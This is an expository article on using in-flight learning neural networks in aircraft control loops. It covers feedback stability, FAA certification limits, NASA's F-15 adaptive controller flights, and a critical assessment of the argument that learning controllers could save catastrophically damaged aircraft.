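# Neural networks in high-assurance control loops and the argument from adaptation

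## Feedback control, neural networks and high-assurance systems

A high-assurance system is one that people may use only after strong evidence shows that dangerous failures are extremely rare. The computer that moves an airliner's control surfaces is a standard example. Since about 1990, engineers have proposed putting neural networks into such computers, mostly in aircraft, and letting the networks keep learning during flight. Their main reason, the adaptation argument, is that a learning controller could adjust to catastrophic damage that nobody foresaw.

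### The control loop

When a pilot pulls the stick back in an aircraft with electronic controls, a computer converts the stick's position into a requested rate for the nose to rise, say three degrees per second. A gyroscope measures how fast the nose is actually rising. The computer subtracts the measured rate from the requested one to get the error, then uses the error to calculate a command for the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. The elevator moves, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose comes up. The gyroscope then measures the new rate, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

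Engineers call the thing under control the plant. Here it is the airframe together with the elevator and the actuator that drives it. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, gave the command for such a loop in its commonest form:

u = K₁ε + K₂∫ε dt + K₃(dε/dt)

The command is u, the error is ε, and the three constants are gains. K₁ sets how strongly the controller responds to the present error, K₂ to the error accumulated over time, and K₃ to how fast the error is changing.

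A higher gain corrects faster, up to a point. In a simple loop where the gain k is the fraction of the error the controller removes each cycle, each error is (1 − k) times the previous one. With k = 0.5, the error halves every cycle. With k = 1.5, the controller overshoots, and an error of 8 becomes −4, then 2, then −1, alternating in sign as it shrinks. The loop is stable only when k is below 2, because above that value each error is larger than the last.

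Sensors, computers and actuators all take time, and this delay lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. If each correction in the toy loop uses the error from one cycle earlier, the loop becomes unstable at k = 1 instead of 2. At k = 1, an error of 8 follows the sequence 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and so on without end, although the same gain without the delay would remove the error in one step.

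A stability margin measures how far a loop is from instability. *Discrete Feedback Systems 1* (Gáspár, Szabó and Bokor, 2019) defines the gain margin as the factor by which the gain can grow before the system becomes unstable. The toy loop at k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 4 without the delay and 2 with it. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. A worked example in *Stability margins* has a phase margin of about 45 degrees at 0.8 radians per second. One oscillation at that frequency lasts nearly eight seconds, so the loop could tolerate about one more second of delay. However, gain and lag often change together, so a loop with ample gain and phase margins may still be close to instability.

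A control loop's behavior depends on the gain of the whole loop, including the plant. The force on an elevator grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft that doubles its speed at the same altitude has about four times the loop gain with no change to its software. In the undelayed toy loop, this raises k from 0.5 to 2 and leaves no stability margin. An aircraft that loses half its elevator to damage has roughly half the loop gain and responds sluggishly, which is dangerous if the airframe needs constant correction to keep flying straight.

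### Four ways to handle a changing plant

The simplest way to handle variation in the plant is a fixed robust controller. The designers choose one set of gains, unchanged in flight, with enough margin to tolerate every version of the plant they expect. This makes the controller conservative, because gains that are safe at high speed may produce a weak response at low speed. Even so, Jacklin (2008) reports in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that engineers generally consider it good practice to use a non-adaptive design wherever one performs acceptably, since they have proven methods for analysing its response and stability.

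Gain scheduling keeps most of that advantage. Engineers compute and test many sets of gains in advance, each for a particular combination of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and store them in a table. In flight the computer looks up the set that fits the current condition. Jacklin called this a partial form of adaptive control and wrote that a fine enough grid can handle virtually any flight conditions defined beforehand. But engineers cannot define every case of damage beforehand, because a wing can lose any amount of surface at any place.

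An adaptive controller can work out new parameters in flight from the aircraft's behaviour without a neural network. For example, a controller might store one number, b, for the effectiveness of the elevator, and divide its commands by b. If the elevator loses half its area, the nose responds at half the predicted rate. The controller then lowers its estimate of b step by step until prediction and measurement agree, by which point its commands have doubled. Control engineers call this kind of estimation system identification. In another arrangement that Jacklin described, a learning algorithm leaves the ordinary controller unchanged and adds a correction to its command.

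Such a scheme works well if the designers know the form of the change and lack only the numbers. Damage may also alter the form. For example, a bent surface might pull the nose to one side by an amount that depends on speed, angle and elevator position together. An adaptive controller with a neural network is meant for this case. Instead of a few physical parameters, it adjusts the many weights of a general-purpose formula, which can represent relationships the designers never specified.

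Both adaptive designs give up the gain and phase margins that the fixed and scheduled designs have. These margins describe a loop with constant gains, and Jacklin wrote that the terms have no meaning for a controller that changes its gains as it operates. Engineers can still calculate the margins in simulation by freezing the gains at each instant, but this doesn't show how the gains will change next.

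### Frozen networks and online learning

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The neuron in Jacklin's paper has six inputs and one output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Most networks pass sums like this through a nonlinear function and feed the results to further neurons. Without that function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With enough of these nonlinear neurons, a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as needed over a limited range of inputs. Engineers therefore use networks to approximate functions, for example to estimate the turning force on an aircraft from its speed, attitude and elevator position.

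Training sets the weights. At each step, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight by an amount that depends on the error. In one common rule, steepest descent, the shift is the error times the input times a small constant, the learning rate. Suppose a single weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, to 0.62, and the output for the same input rises to 1.24. Further steps bring the output closer to 1.6.

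More than one set of weights may fit. Jacklin mentioned two accelerometers on a wing that measure the same acceleration. While their readings agree, weights of 1 and 3 give exactly the same output as weights of 2 and 2. An inspector therefore cannot ask whether the network has found the correct weights, because there is no single correct set. The choice still matters, because if the second accelerometer fails and reads zero, the network with weights of 2 and 2 gives twice the output of the other.

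A frozen network finishes learning before it enters service. Its weights then stay fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output, and a controller built on it is a fixed controller, however complicated its formula. With online learning, the update rule keeps running during flight, and the weights at any moment depend on everything the aircraft has done since learning began. Jacklin argued that most of these controllers are deterministic, because the same starting weights and history of inputs would produce the same behaviour. However, that history is unpredictable. He also allowed that a computer restart in mid-flight is a valid worry, because the controller would no longer be working from the starting point its testers used.

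The whole dispute depends on whether a system is frozen before use or keeps learning in operation, and regulators make the same distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first officially released in August 2024 according to an FAA briefing (2024). The roadmap calls a frozen system "learned AI". Its developers carry out the safety work before use, and repeat it for the new version if they retrain the system on data from service. "Learning AI" keeps changing in operation. Every update may create a new version, so no one can qualify each one, and the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treated this as a research topic, warned that a system may adapt in ways that make it worse, and suggested that learning systems may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

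The adaptation argument supports only online learning. A frozen network may be a more accurate or smaller approximation than an engineer's table, but, like the table, it cannot update itself after unforeseen damage.

### What high assurance demands

The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe. It classes a failure condition as catastrophic if the condition would result in multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which in a numerical analysis means an average probability of the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

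The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one per ten million hours for all systems together. Checking the combined rate for all possible hazards was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

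The number applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 90 million hours in thirty years. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have less than a one-in-ten chance of occurring in that time. Flight experience alone can't show that a system meets the limit, because the fleet would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Manufacturers instead combine measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of how the parts fail together.

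Even if a system meets the limit on failure probability, the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. In a learning controller, three computers that run the same network on the same sensor data will learn the same mistake, so the two spares protect against a broken circuit board but not against learning errors.

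Failure rates suit parts that wear out, but a software error is present in every copy from the start. The traditional remedy, testing everything, fails for complex systems because testers may be unable to list every state the system can reach or to run all the tests needed. Testing every combination of three controller parameters at five values each takes 125 runs; with ten parameters, it takes nearly ten million. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process that becomes more rigorous as the potential harm from a malfunction increases. The usual standard for software is DO-178. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements for each component, and record how every requirement connects to the design and the tests.

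Neural networks, even frozen ones, lack the traceability of ordinary code. An engineer can explain why a line of code is there, but a network's detailed design is its weights, perhaps thousands of them, and the FAA concedes in its roadmap that nobody can trace these back to higher-level requirements. Online learning adds a further difficulty because the weights change in flight, after engineers have tested them.

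This checking is called verification and validation, or V&V. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what is actually needed. Usage varies. Jacklin used "validation" for testing the finished code against its requirements, whereas the FAA uses it for checking that the requirements are complete and correct. Suppose a specification requires the controller to restore normal pitch response within two seconds of losing half the elevator. Verification establishes whether the controller does this, and validation establishes whether two seconds is soon enough and whether the loss of half the elevator is the right damage to plan for. A controller intended for unforeseen damage is hard to validate because its purpose is hard to state as a testable requirement.

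A controller that keeps learning in flight is justified only if it saves more aircraft after unforeseen damage than it endangers on ordinary flights. Jacklin warned that a malfunction in such a controller could make a healthy aircraft unflyable. Engineers must also be able to demonstrate that the controller is safe before anyone depends on it, and it must do better than fixed or scheduled controllers, which are much easier to check.

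## Early proposals for neural networks in critical systems

In 1989 Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published a proof that neural networks are general-purpose approximators. Over the next twenty years, engineers proposed networks for sleep clinics, power stations, car engines and fighter aircraft. These roles required very different amounts of trust, because a network in an advisory role interprets measurements for a person who decides what to do, while a network in the loop changes what the machine does without anyone checking its output first.

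Schumann and Liu's *Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems* (2010) collected work of both sorts. The publisher advertised it as the first book to deal directly with the verification and validation that neural networks must pass for safety-critical uses. If that advertising claim is even roughly right, the proposals came about two decades before any book on how to check them. The book's opening survey covers aircraft control, cars, power systems, medicine and a few other uses.

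### Hospitals, power stations and cars

Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997), in *Practical assessment of neural network applications*, examined one medical system and one for cars. The medical system was Questar, a monitor for sleep disorders that Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments. It scores how awake a patient is from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Specialists used to do this by hand in 30-second steps, which took about an hour for a single night. Questar gives a score for every second and processes a night's recording in ten seconds. Clinicians use it as an aid to diagnosis, so a doctor who doubts a score can go back to the recording.

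Tech Monitor reported from a conference in Oxford on a trial at Blyth Power Station in northern England, where a neural network monitored the health of machinery. An International Atomic Energy Agency report on expert systems includes a paper on using neural networks for diagnostics in nuclear plants.

Another trial in the Tech Monitor report shows that an advisory role is not always safe. A small firm, Neural Solutions, was developing an alarm monitor to reduce false alarms in intensive care units. But a network that suppresses false alarms may also suppress a real one, and then the nurse has no reason to check the patient.

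Nabney and colleagues studied a car in which the network's output would have gone straight to the engine. Aston University and a manufacturer of engine management systems were building a prototype to help set the ignition timing and the amount of fuel. An ordinary engine computer looks these settings up in tables, which engineers fill in by tuning a running engine. They typically divide each input into 16 bands, so speed and load alone give 256 combinations, and adding temperature makes 4,096. Most cells stay empty, and the computer fills the gaps with straight lines between the measured values, which leaves a kink wherever two lines meet. The Aston team wanted to use a network to fit a smooth surface instead, and had so far shown that this worked on part of the problem.

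This network would have been in the control loop, but it was to be trained on engine data and replace the interpolation scheme. It was proposed because it would give smoother settings, not because it could handle unforeseen damage. Other engineers had proposed networks for controlling a car's drive train by 1992, and by 2008 work on neural control had extended to Toyota's Prius hybrid. The chapters on submarine depth control and fuel cells in Schumann and Liu's book report simulation results.

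### The British reviews

The Aston researchers did their assessment with Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects products for safety and quality. They wrote guidelines for assessors trained on conventional software, who had to check whether the developers had worked in a controlled and planned way and whether the network had passed its tests and met its specification. Because a network gets its behaviour from examples, the researchers treated the data as part of the program and put it under the same control as other project documents. Developers also had to record the random seeds that set the starting weights, so that someone else could repeat the training.

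Both projects were weak on specification. Questar's developers set their performance targets only at the end, and the engine team had not ranked its objectives, although performance, emissions and economy can conflict. Questar's testing was thorough and included a comparison with hand-made scores on 7,200 samples. However, the monitor tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and it could not warn that a recording was unlike its training data. The developers had also calculated error bars to show how uncertain each output was, but these were unreliable on new data. A controller with the same weakness would act on an odd output that a doctor might notice.

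Nabney and colleagues concluded that engineers should be able to verify and validate a methodically developed network about as effectively as conventional software. But they considered only networks trained on examples with known right answers. They left closed-loop controllers for later work because these need a different kind of training and raise questions of stability. They also pointed out that most networks rely on the assumption that the process behind the data does not change over time. Damage to an aircraft changes that process, so their conclusion does not apply to a network that has to learn in flight.

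Several wider British studies followed. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarised a two-year investigation into process monitoring and control by the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain. In the same year the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published Lisboa's review of safety-related networks across industry. The rail industry was at an earlier stage, and RSSB's project *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, which ended in 2003, was still looking for possible applications.

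Kurd and Kelly, software-safety researchers at the University of York, cited the HSE review in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* for the range of uses, which included medicine, industrial control and defence. They observed that developers had restricted networks to advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. A safety argument is the core of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Comerlato (2002) similarly wrote in *Artificial Neural Networks in Safety Critical Systems*, a Brazilian doctoral thesis, that networks were little used in such systems because there was no approach to certifying them.

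The explanation is plausible, though lack of need may account for some of the restraint. Nabney and colleagues advised using networks only for problems that ordinary algorithms cannot practically solve, and controlling a plant that already has a good controller is not one of them. The observation also describes the early 2000s. A much later HSE report on about 250 cases of AI lists the control of equipment and process plant among four main areas of use, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, although that category is broader than neural networks.

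### Flight control

Aircraft researchers were less cautious about using neural networks in the control loop, at least on test flights. In 1996 Wen, Callahan and Napolitano, of a software laboratory run by NASA and West Virginia University, reported on work towards a verifiable neural network controller. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Charles Jorgensen proposed controlling an aircraft with a dynamic cell structure, a type of network that can add neurons as it learns.

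The design that eventually got furthest in flight testing came from Anthony Calise, Rolf Rysdyk and their colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues trace NASA's later controller to two of the group's 1998 papers, one on a tailless fighter and the other on fault tolerance. In this design, a conventional controller calculates its commands from an approximate model of the aircraft, and the network learns to correct for the model's errors. Engineers could therefore keep a controller they understood and limit what the network added.

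NASA's test aircraft was an F-15 fighter with extra control surfaces near the nose and engine nozzles that could redirect the thrust. According to Tech Briefs, the first network to fly on it supplied only stability and control derivatives, which are numbers for how strongly the aircraft responds to a change in, say, its angle to the airflow or the position of a control surface. Another algorithm used these numbers to calculate the controller's gains. The test began a joint programme between NASA and Boeing's research division, Phantom Works.

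This network flew 15 times over four weeks in the spring of 1999, the last time on 23 April. According to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the network had learned the derivatives from wind-tunnel data before take-off, its weights stayed fixed during each flight, and the tests validated only the non-learning parts of the system. FlightGlobal reported instead that after a failure the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second. NASA ran the programme, so its account is safer to rely on. FlightGlobal may have mistaken the recalculation of gains for learning, or described what the finished system was supposed to do. Either way, the 1999 flights tested a frozen network, so they provide no evidence for the adaptation argument.

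Online learning took longer. NASA planned ten flights in the summer of 2002 to calibrate instruments and collect data, followed by flights of a learning system called Generation 1 in early 2003 and its successor, Generation 2, in early 2004. Generation 1 kept the frozen network to provide a first estimate of the aircraft's derivatives. A separate algorithm measured the derivatives in flight, and a dynamic cell structure learned the differences between the estimated and measured values. SpaceNews later reported that the team had evaluated both the measuring algorithm and the learning network in flight, and called this a proof of technology for the Generation 1 controller.

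Generation 2 used the Georgia Tech design. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records that the team engaged the network in flight in 2006, two years later than planned, and let it learn while the flight control system simulated failures. According to Williams in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, the programme aimed to improve performance in normal flight and to keep the aircraft stable after failures, including unforeseen damage. The designers of a later revision, Generation 2a, wanted the network to adapt fast enough to help the pilot without disturbing the aircraft as it learned.

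An indirect adaptive controller estimates how the aircraft has changed and then works out new settings from the estimate. A direct one corrects the error between the wanted and the actual response without finding its cause. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls Generation 2 "direct adaptive" for this reason and notes that it needs no parameter estimation. Generation 1 depended on such estimates, so it was indirect. In the 2002 fact sheet, however, NASA called Generation 1 direct and in one place called Generation 2 indirect, which contradicts its own description of how they worked. SpaceNews repeated the "direct" label for Generation 1.

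After the F-15, NASA planned to move to an Air Force C-17 transport, and the fact sheet mentions reusable launch vehicles and uninhabited aircraft as later possibilities.

### What each community counted as evidence

The F-15 programme brought together two NASA centres, Boeing, Georgia Tech and research groups in West Virginia. These participants, and the safety researchers and regulators outside the programme, had different ideas of what would show that a network was safe.

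Control theorists wanted a mathematical proof of stability, and Larson and colleagues cite one for the Generation 2 design. This Lyapunov stability proof shows that the tracking error and the network's weights stay within bounds. It covers every situation that meets its assumptions, which no set of tests can do. But a bounded error may still be larger than a pilot can cope with, and severe damage to the aircraft may violate the proof's assumptions.

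NASA's engineers wrote a test procedure for each requirement, and both the person running the test and a witness judged whether the software had passed. They compared how the program ran in a desktop simulation and on the flight hardware, and later compared flight recordings with the simulator's predictions. They left some minor faults in place and worked around them. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the main protection was a set of monitors that would switch the network off and return the aircraft to its conventional controller.

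Switching back to the conventional controller made sense for a research flight, because the failures were artificial and that controller still worked. It would be a weaker protection after the kind of damage the network was meant for, because the conventional controller might no longer be able to fly the aircraft. The flight tests could therefore show that the experiment was safe, but not that the network would be safe in an emergency.

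One of the programme's stated aims was to develop verification and validation methods. In stating this aim, NASA called the software "non-deterministic", a label that Jacklin later disputed for most adaptive controllers.

Safety researchers disagreed about whether test results could ever be enough. Nabney and colleagues thought any assessment of a network had to be statistical, because its weights are hard to interpret. They saw a possible advantage in this, because safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. Kurd and Kelly knew the Aston work but were not satisfied. They wrote that error bars might help with uncertain outputs, but that the network remained a black box. Engineers who could not analyse what it computes would, they argued, struggle to identify its hazards. They wanted safety arguments based on analysis as well as tests.

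Kurd and Kelly's case is strongest where the stakes are highest. If a network passed 7,200 independent tests without error, a standard statistical bound would put its error rate below about one in 2,400, with 95 per cent confidence. That might be good enough for a sleep monitor whose output a doctor reviews, but it is far above the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, even allowing for the difference between a rate per test and a rate per flight hour. However, Kurd and Kelly had set out what a safety argument would need to establish, and did not yet have a complete one for any real network.

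Regulators and standards bodies wanted a documented case for the finished product. Kurd and Kelly worked from Defence Standard 00-55, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 1996. It requires a reasoned justification, based on objective evidence, that the software meets its safety requirements. For civil aircraft, the FAA expected the traceable development process described earlier. A successful test flight could serve as evidence under either approach but was not sufficient on its own.

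Kurd and Kelly suggested making the argument easier by letting a network learn during development but not after deployment. Freezing the network in this way would have ruled out the in-flight learning that NASA had set out to demonstrate with the F-15.

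## The argument that learning helps in catastrophic failures

NASA let the F-15's network learn in flight because it wanted a controller that could handle damage nobody had planned for. Jorgensen gave an early version of this argument in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, writing that engineers had no general method for controlling a system that changes over time and has an unknown structure, and that adaptive neural networks showed promise for such problems. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later made the argument for aircraft and spacecraft. Gyroscopes and valves may break during a long space mission or an uncrewed flight, when nobody can repair them, so the controller has to detect the change and correct for it. They added that such a controller is safe to use only if engineers can properly verify and validate it.

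Jacklin says gain scheduling cannot handle catastrophic failures because a table of every possible failure would need "infinite sets of conditions". Taken literally, this argument would also rule out scheduling gains by airspeed, which has infinitely many values. A table works for airspeed because neighbouring speeds need similar gains and the aircraft can measure its speed.

Calise, Rysdyk and Leonhardt (1999), in *Development of An Intelligent Flight Propulsion Control System*, gave a better reason. NASA had designed an emergency controller that steers a Boeing 747 with engine thrust alone. Its gains depended on speed, altitude, centre of gravity, flaps, landing gear and the engines still running, but also on the type of failure, such as whether the control surfaces had jammed or were floating freely. Designers therefore had to anticipate the failure. Aircraft have sensors for airspeed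 but not for how much of a wing is missing, so someone in the cockpit also had to know which failure had happened.

### The premises

These points explain why a table may fail. To justify a learning controller, the argument needs five premises:

1. **The damaged aircraft can still fly.** Its remaining surfaces and engines must have enough control authority, meaning enough force to keep it in the air and steer it. If a wing has come off, no controller will help.
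2. **The existing controller and the pilot would lose the aircraft.** This is false if a robust fixed controller tolerates the damage, if a gain table covers it, or if a skilled crew can land anyway.
3. **Learning produces a workable controller in time.** This is false if the aircraft goes out of control before the weights settle, or if they settle on values that make things worse.
4. **The learner does little harm to other aircraft.** This is false if software faults or bad learning destroy healthy aircraft as often as good learning saves damaged ones.
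5. **Engineers can show all of this before anyone depends on the controller.** This is false if they cannot say which kinds of damage the tests must cover, or if the relevant failure rates are too low to measure.

Learning can save an aircraft only when the damage is too severe for the existing controller but still leaves the aircraft flyable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, points out that a well-designed fixed controller already stays stable through a fairly large range of changes. Improving the fixed controller therefore narrows the range of damage in which learning can help.

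### Accidents and remaining control

Bosworth motivates the F-15 work with the loss of an aircraft in 1984. He does not name it, but his description fits the B-1A, a prototype American bomber whose wings could swing forward and back. Swinging the wings moves the point where the lift acts, so the crew has to transfer fuel to keep the aircraft balanced. On this flight the wings moved without the fuel transfer, and Bosworth says the change in stability was more than the control system could tolerate.

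This accident supports the claim that a fixed controller can fail. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because Bosworth does not say whether the tail surfaces could still produce enough force to hold the nose. The designers also knew that fuel had to move with the wings, so they could have planned for this case, for instance with a lock that stopped the wings until the fuel had moved.

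In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner failed and the aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure, so it no longer responded to the pilots' flight controls. They steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed but most of the people on board survived. The only remaining control authority came from the engines. A neural network connected to the elevator would have achieved nothing, because the elevator could not move.

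The accident investigators' response fits this reading. Calise and colleagues report that the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended research into backup flight controls, with a separate power source, for new wide-body airliners. The board was asking for redundancy, and a learning controller is only one possible way to use it.

Sioux City was one of many accidents in which crews resorted to engine thrust to control the aircraft. According to *Simulator Evaluation of Simplified Propulsion-Only Emergency Flight Control Systems on Transport Aircraft*, most of them ended in a crash, and more than 1,100 people died. Burcham, Fullerton and Gilyard found that the throttles gave some control in every aircraft they studied, but pilots in simulators found landing that way extremely difficult. NASA later landed an F-15 and an MD-11 airliner using computer-controlled thrust and no flight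 controls. Those controllers used gains worked out in advance, so the accidents are better evidence for giving crews an emergency controller than for making that controller learn.

Researchers have studied the crash of El Al Flight 1862 more closely for this purpose than any other accident. On 4 October 1992 the cargo Boeing 747 lost both engines on its right wing near Amsterdam. The engines tore away part of the wing's leading edge and disabled two hydraulic systems. At about 260 knots, the pilots needed full rudder and 60 to 70 per cent of the control wheel's travel just to keep the aircraft under control. They flew several circuits to lose height and line up with the runway, then lost control, and the aircraft hit an apartment building.

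Experts disagreed about whether anyone could have landed it. The official Dutch investigators considered a successful landing highly improbable. In 1997 engineers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR reconstructed the flight from its data recorder and concluded that the aircraft was recoverable with unconventional handling. The recovery depended partly on the crew dumping more fuel. A lighter aircraft needed less thrust from the two left engines, so more control was available to counter the pull to one side, and it could approach at 200 to 210 knots.

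If the Delft analysis is right, the aircraft still had control authority, but saving it depended in large part on decisions about weight, speed and route. A network that corrects commands to the control surfaces makes none of these decisions. It might have made the aircraft easier to control while the crew worked out what to do, which is a smaller benefit than saving it.

*MPC fault-tolerant flight control case study* also supports the view that the aircraft was flyable. It used model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly predicts the results of possible commands and chooses the best. In simulation, this controller brought the damaged 747 down to ground level without entering the condition in which the real crew lost control. However, the study assumed that a diagnostic system would tell the controller which actuators had failed and how the aerodynamics had changed. A learning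 controller would have had to discover equivalent information in flight, so the result provides little evidence about whether it could have learned quickly enough.

Crews sometimes land badly damaged aircraft without help from adaptive control. In 2003 a missile hit an Airbus A300 freighter over Baghdad, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulics and part of its left wing. The crew controlled it with engine thrust alone and landed it. It therefore can't be counted among the aircraft that learning would have saved, although advocates of adaptive control can reply, with some justification, that survival should not depend on such exceptional pilots.

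Researchers have also cited two Boeing 737s whose rudders swung fully to one side and a Boeing 767 whose thrust reverser deployed in flight. Whether each aircraft could have been saved depends on whether the other control surfaces could overpower the fault at that speed, and on how many seconds the crew had. Overall, the accidents make it plausible that some lost aircraft were still flyable. They do not show how often this happens, and none establishes that an aircraft was lost for lack of a controller that could learn.

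### What learning adds to other controllers

In 1999 simulations, Calise and colleagues tested their own adaptive design, which used the Georgia Tech group's learning network to fly an airliner on engine thrust alone. The tests included rapid changes in the requested pitch and roll rates, and lowering the flaps from 0 to 20 degrees at 180 knots. The results were similar to those of NASA's gain-scheduled controller, even though the designers had only crude estimates of how the aircraft behaved. Handling was poor at best, because engines respond slowly and their thrust has hard limits. The group left trials with pilots to a second phase.

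The learning controller matched a carefully tuned table with much less preparation, which is a respectable result. Its designers also expected it to work on different aircraft without a redesign, which would save a great deal of engineering. But less engineering work doesn't mean that fewer aircraft are lost. To support the adaptation argument, the controller has to outperform the table on failures that the table's designers had not anticipated.

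Between 2004 and 2008, a European research group had pilots fly simulated damaged aircraft, with the El Al accident as a main test case. Smaili and Breeman report that after the control system had reconfigured itself, pilots could return to the airport and make a survivable approach and landing. In most cases, the pilots said the aircraft felt conventional again. The group's simulated 747 had electronic controls that could move all 30 surfaces separately, which the real aircraft lacked, so some of the improvement may have come from having more ways to steer.

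Unforeseen damage does not necessarily require a neural network either. In *Evaluation of a sliding mode fault-tolerant controller for the El Al incident* (2010), Alwi, Edwards and colleagues had pilots fly the same scenario with sliding mode control, which forces the error to shrink along a chosen path despite disturbances. They designed the controller without knowing the type of failure and gave it no fault detection. The case for a learning controller therefore has to show that it outperforms this kind of controller, as well as that a gain table would fail.

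### Learning in time

When an aircraft becomes unstable, a neural network has limited time to adapt before the crew loses control. Suppose that damage makes an error in the nose angle double every second, and that the crew loses control at 16 degrees. An error of 1 degree would reach 16 degrees in four seconds. Bosworth gives the interval between weight updates on the F-15 as 0.0125 seconds, so its network would have 320 updates to stop the growth. If the error doubled every quarter of a second, the network would have 80 updates.

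Designers can make each update larger, but Jacklin reports that fast adaptation often makes the tracking error oscillate rapidly, especially when the sensor signals are noisy. He found no formula that works in practice for balancing fast adaptation against this oscillation. Engineers usually have to look for a balance in detailed simulations, which again means choosing what damage to simulate.

A learner also needs informative data. In a simulation by Gupta and colleagues, a failure became apparent when the pilot moved the stick quickly one way and then the other, which caused the network to adapt. A crew with a crippled aircraft might move the controls as gently as possible. The network would then have less to learn from until the first large manoeuvre, perhaps on the approach to land.

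Gupta and colleagues tested the network on failures of the F-15's canards, the extra surfaces in front of its wings. The simulated aircraft flew at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The researchers multiplied the canards' normal response by factors from −0.5 to 2, where a negative factor moves the canards the wrong way. The network noticeably reduced the jolt that followed failures with negative factors, but not the smaller jolt that followed failures with positive ones.

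The network made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the stick afterwards, even in the case where it had reduced the jolt most. So the pilot could still control the pitch with the network switched off, and these failures fell outside the range in which the aircraft would need learning to survive. The experiment shows that learning can soften a failure, but it does not test whether learning can save an aircraft that would otherwise be lost.

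Another comparison showed how a damaged aircraft might fly with a fully trained network. The delay between stick movement and response was 0.026 seconds, against 0.005 for the healthy aircraft, and the damping fell from 1.1 to 0.63. Damping measures how quickly an oscillation dies away, and at 1 or more there is no oscillation. The damaged aircraft was therefore flyable but less steady. Because the comparison was with a healthy aircraft, it does not show how much of the remaining handling quality came from learning.

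### The break-even point

Even a learner that works may not be worth carrying, because it flies on every healthy aircraft too. Suppose that failures which adaptation could turn from fatal to survivable occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or once in 100 million hours. Suppose also that learning saves half of these aircraft. The benefit is then

10⁻⁸ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ aircraft saved per flight hour.

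The learner must destroy healthy aircraft less often than it saves failing ones, which here means less than once in 200 million hours. The figures are invented, but they show how demanding the requirement is. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier, which flies 90 million hours in thirty years, would expect 0.9 of these failures, and the learner would save 0.45 of an aircraft. The operators could not tell from experience whether the learner was doing more good than harm.

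The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is five times stricter than this break-even rate. A learner that destroyed three aircraft in a billion hours and saved five would reduce losses overall but exceed the limit. A learner could also meet the limit and still do more harm than good. If the treatable failures were ten times rarer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a learner that exactly met the limit would destroy two aircraft for every one it saved.

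Learning could harm damaged aircraft as well as healthy ones. Many failures are survivable without any adaptation, and a learner may respond badly to them. If such failures occurred once in a million hours and learning made one in 200 of them fatal, the added losses alone would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ aircraft per hour, enough to cancel the whole benefit. A fair trial therefore has to include moderate damage that the ordinary controller handles well.

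*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) showed that a learner can easily introduce a dangerous fault. The researchers ran 487 ten-second simulations of a research model of the F-15's adaptive controller, built in 2001, with different values for eleven controller settings. In slightly more than half of the runs, the software produced an invalid result instead of a number. This never happened when they removed the neural networks and repeated the tests.

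The failures occurred because the network that corrected the roll commands fed a value into an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting that value fixed the problem. The failure rate can't be used to estimate the danger in flight, because the researchers deliberately varied the settings and the model was not flight software. Even so, the fault was in code needed only for learning, and it might have caused an undamaged aircraft to crash.

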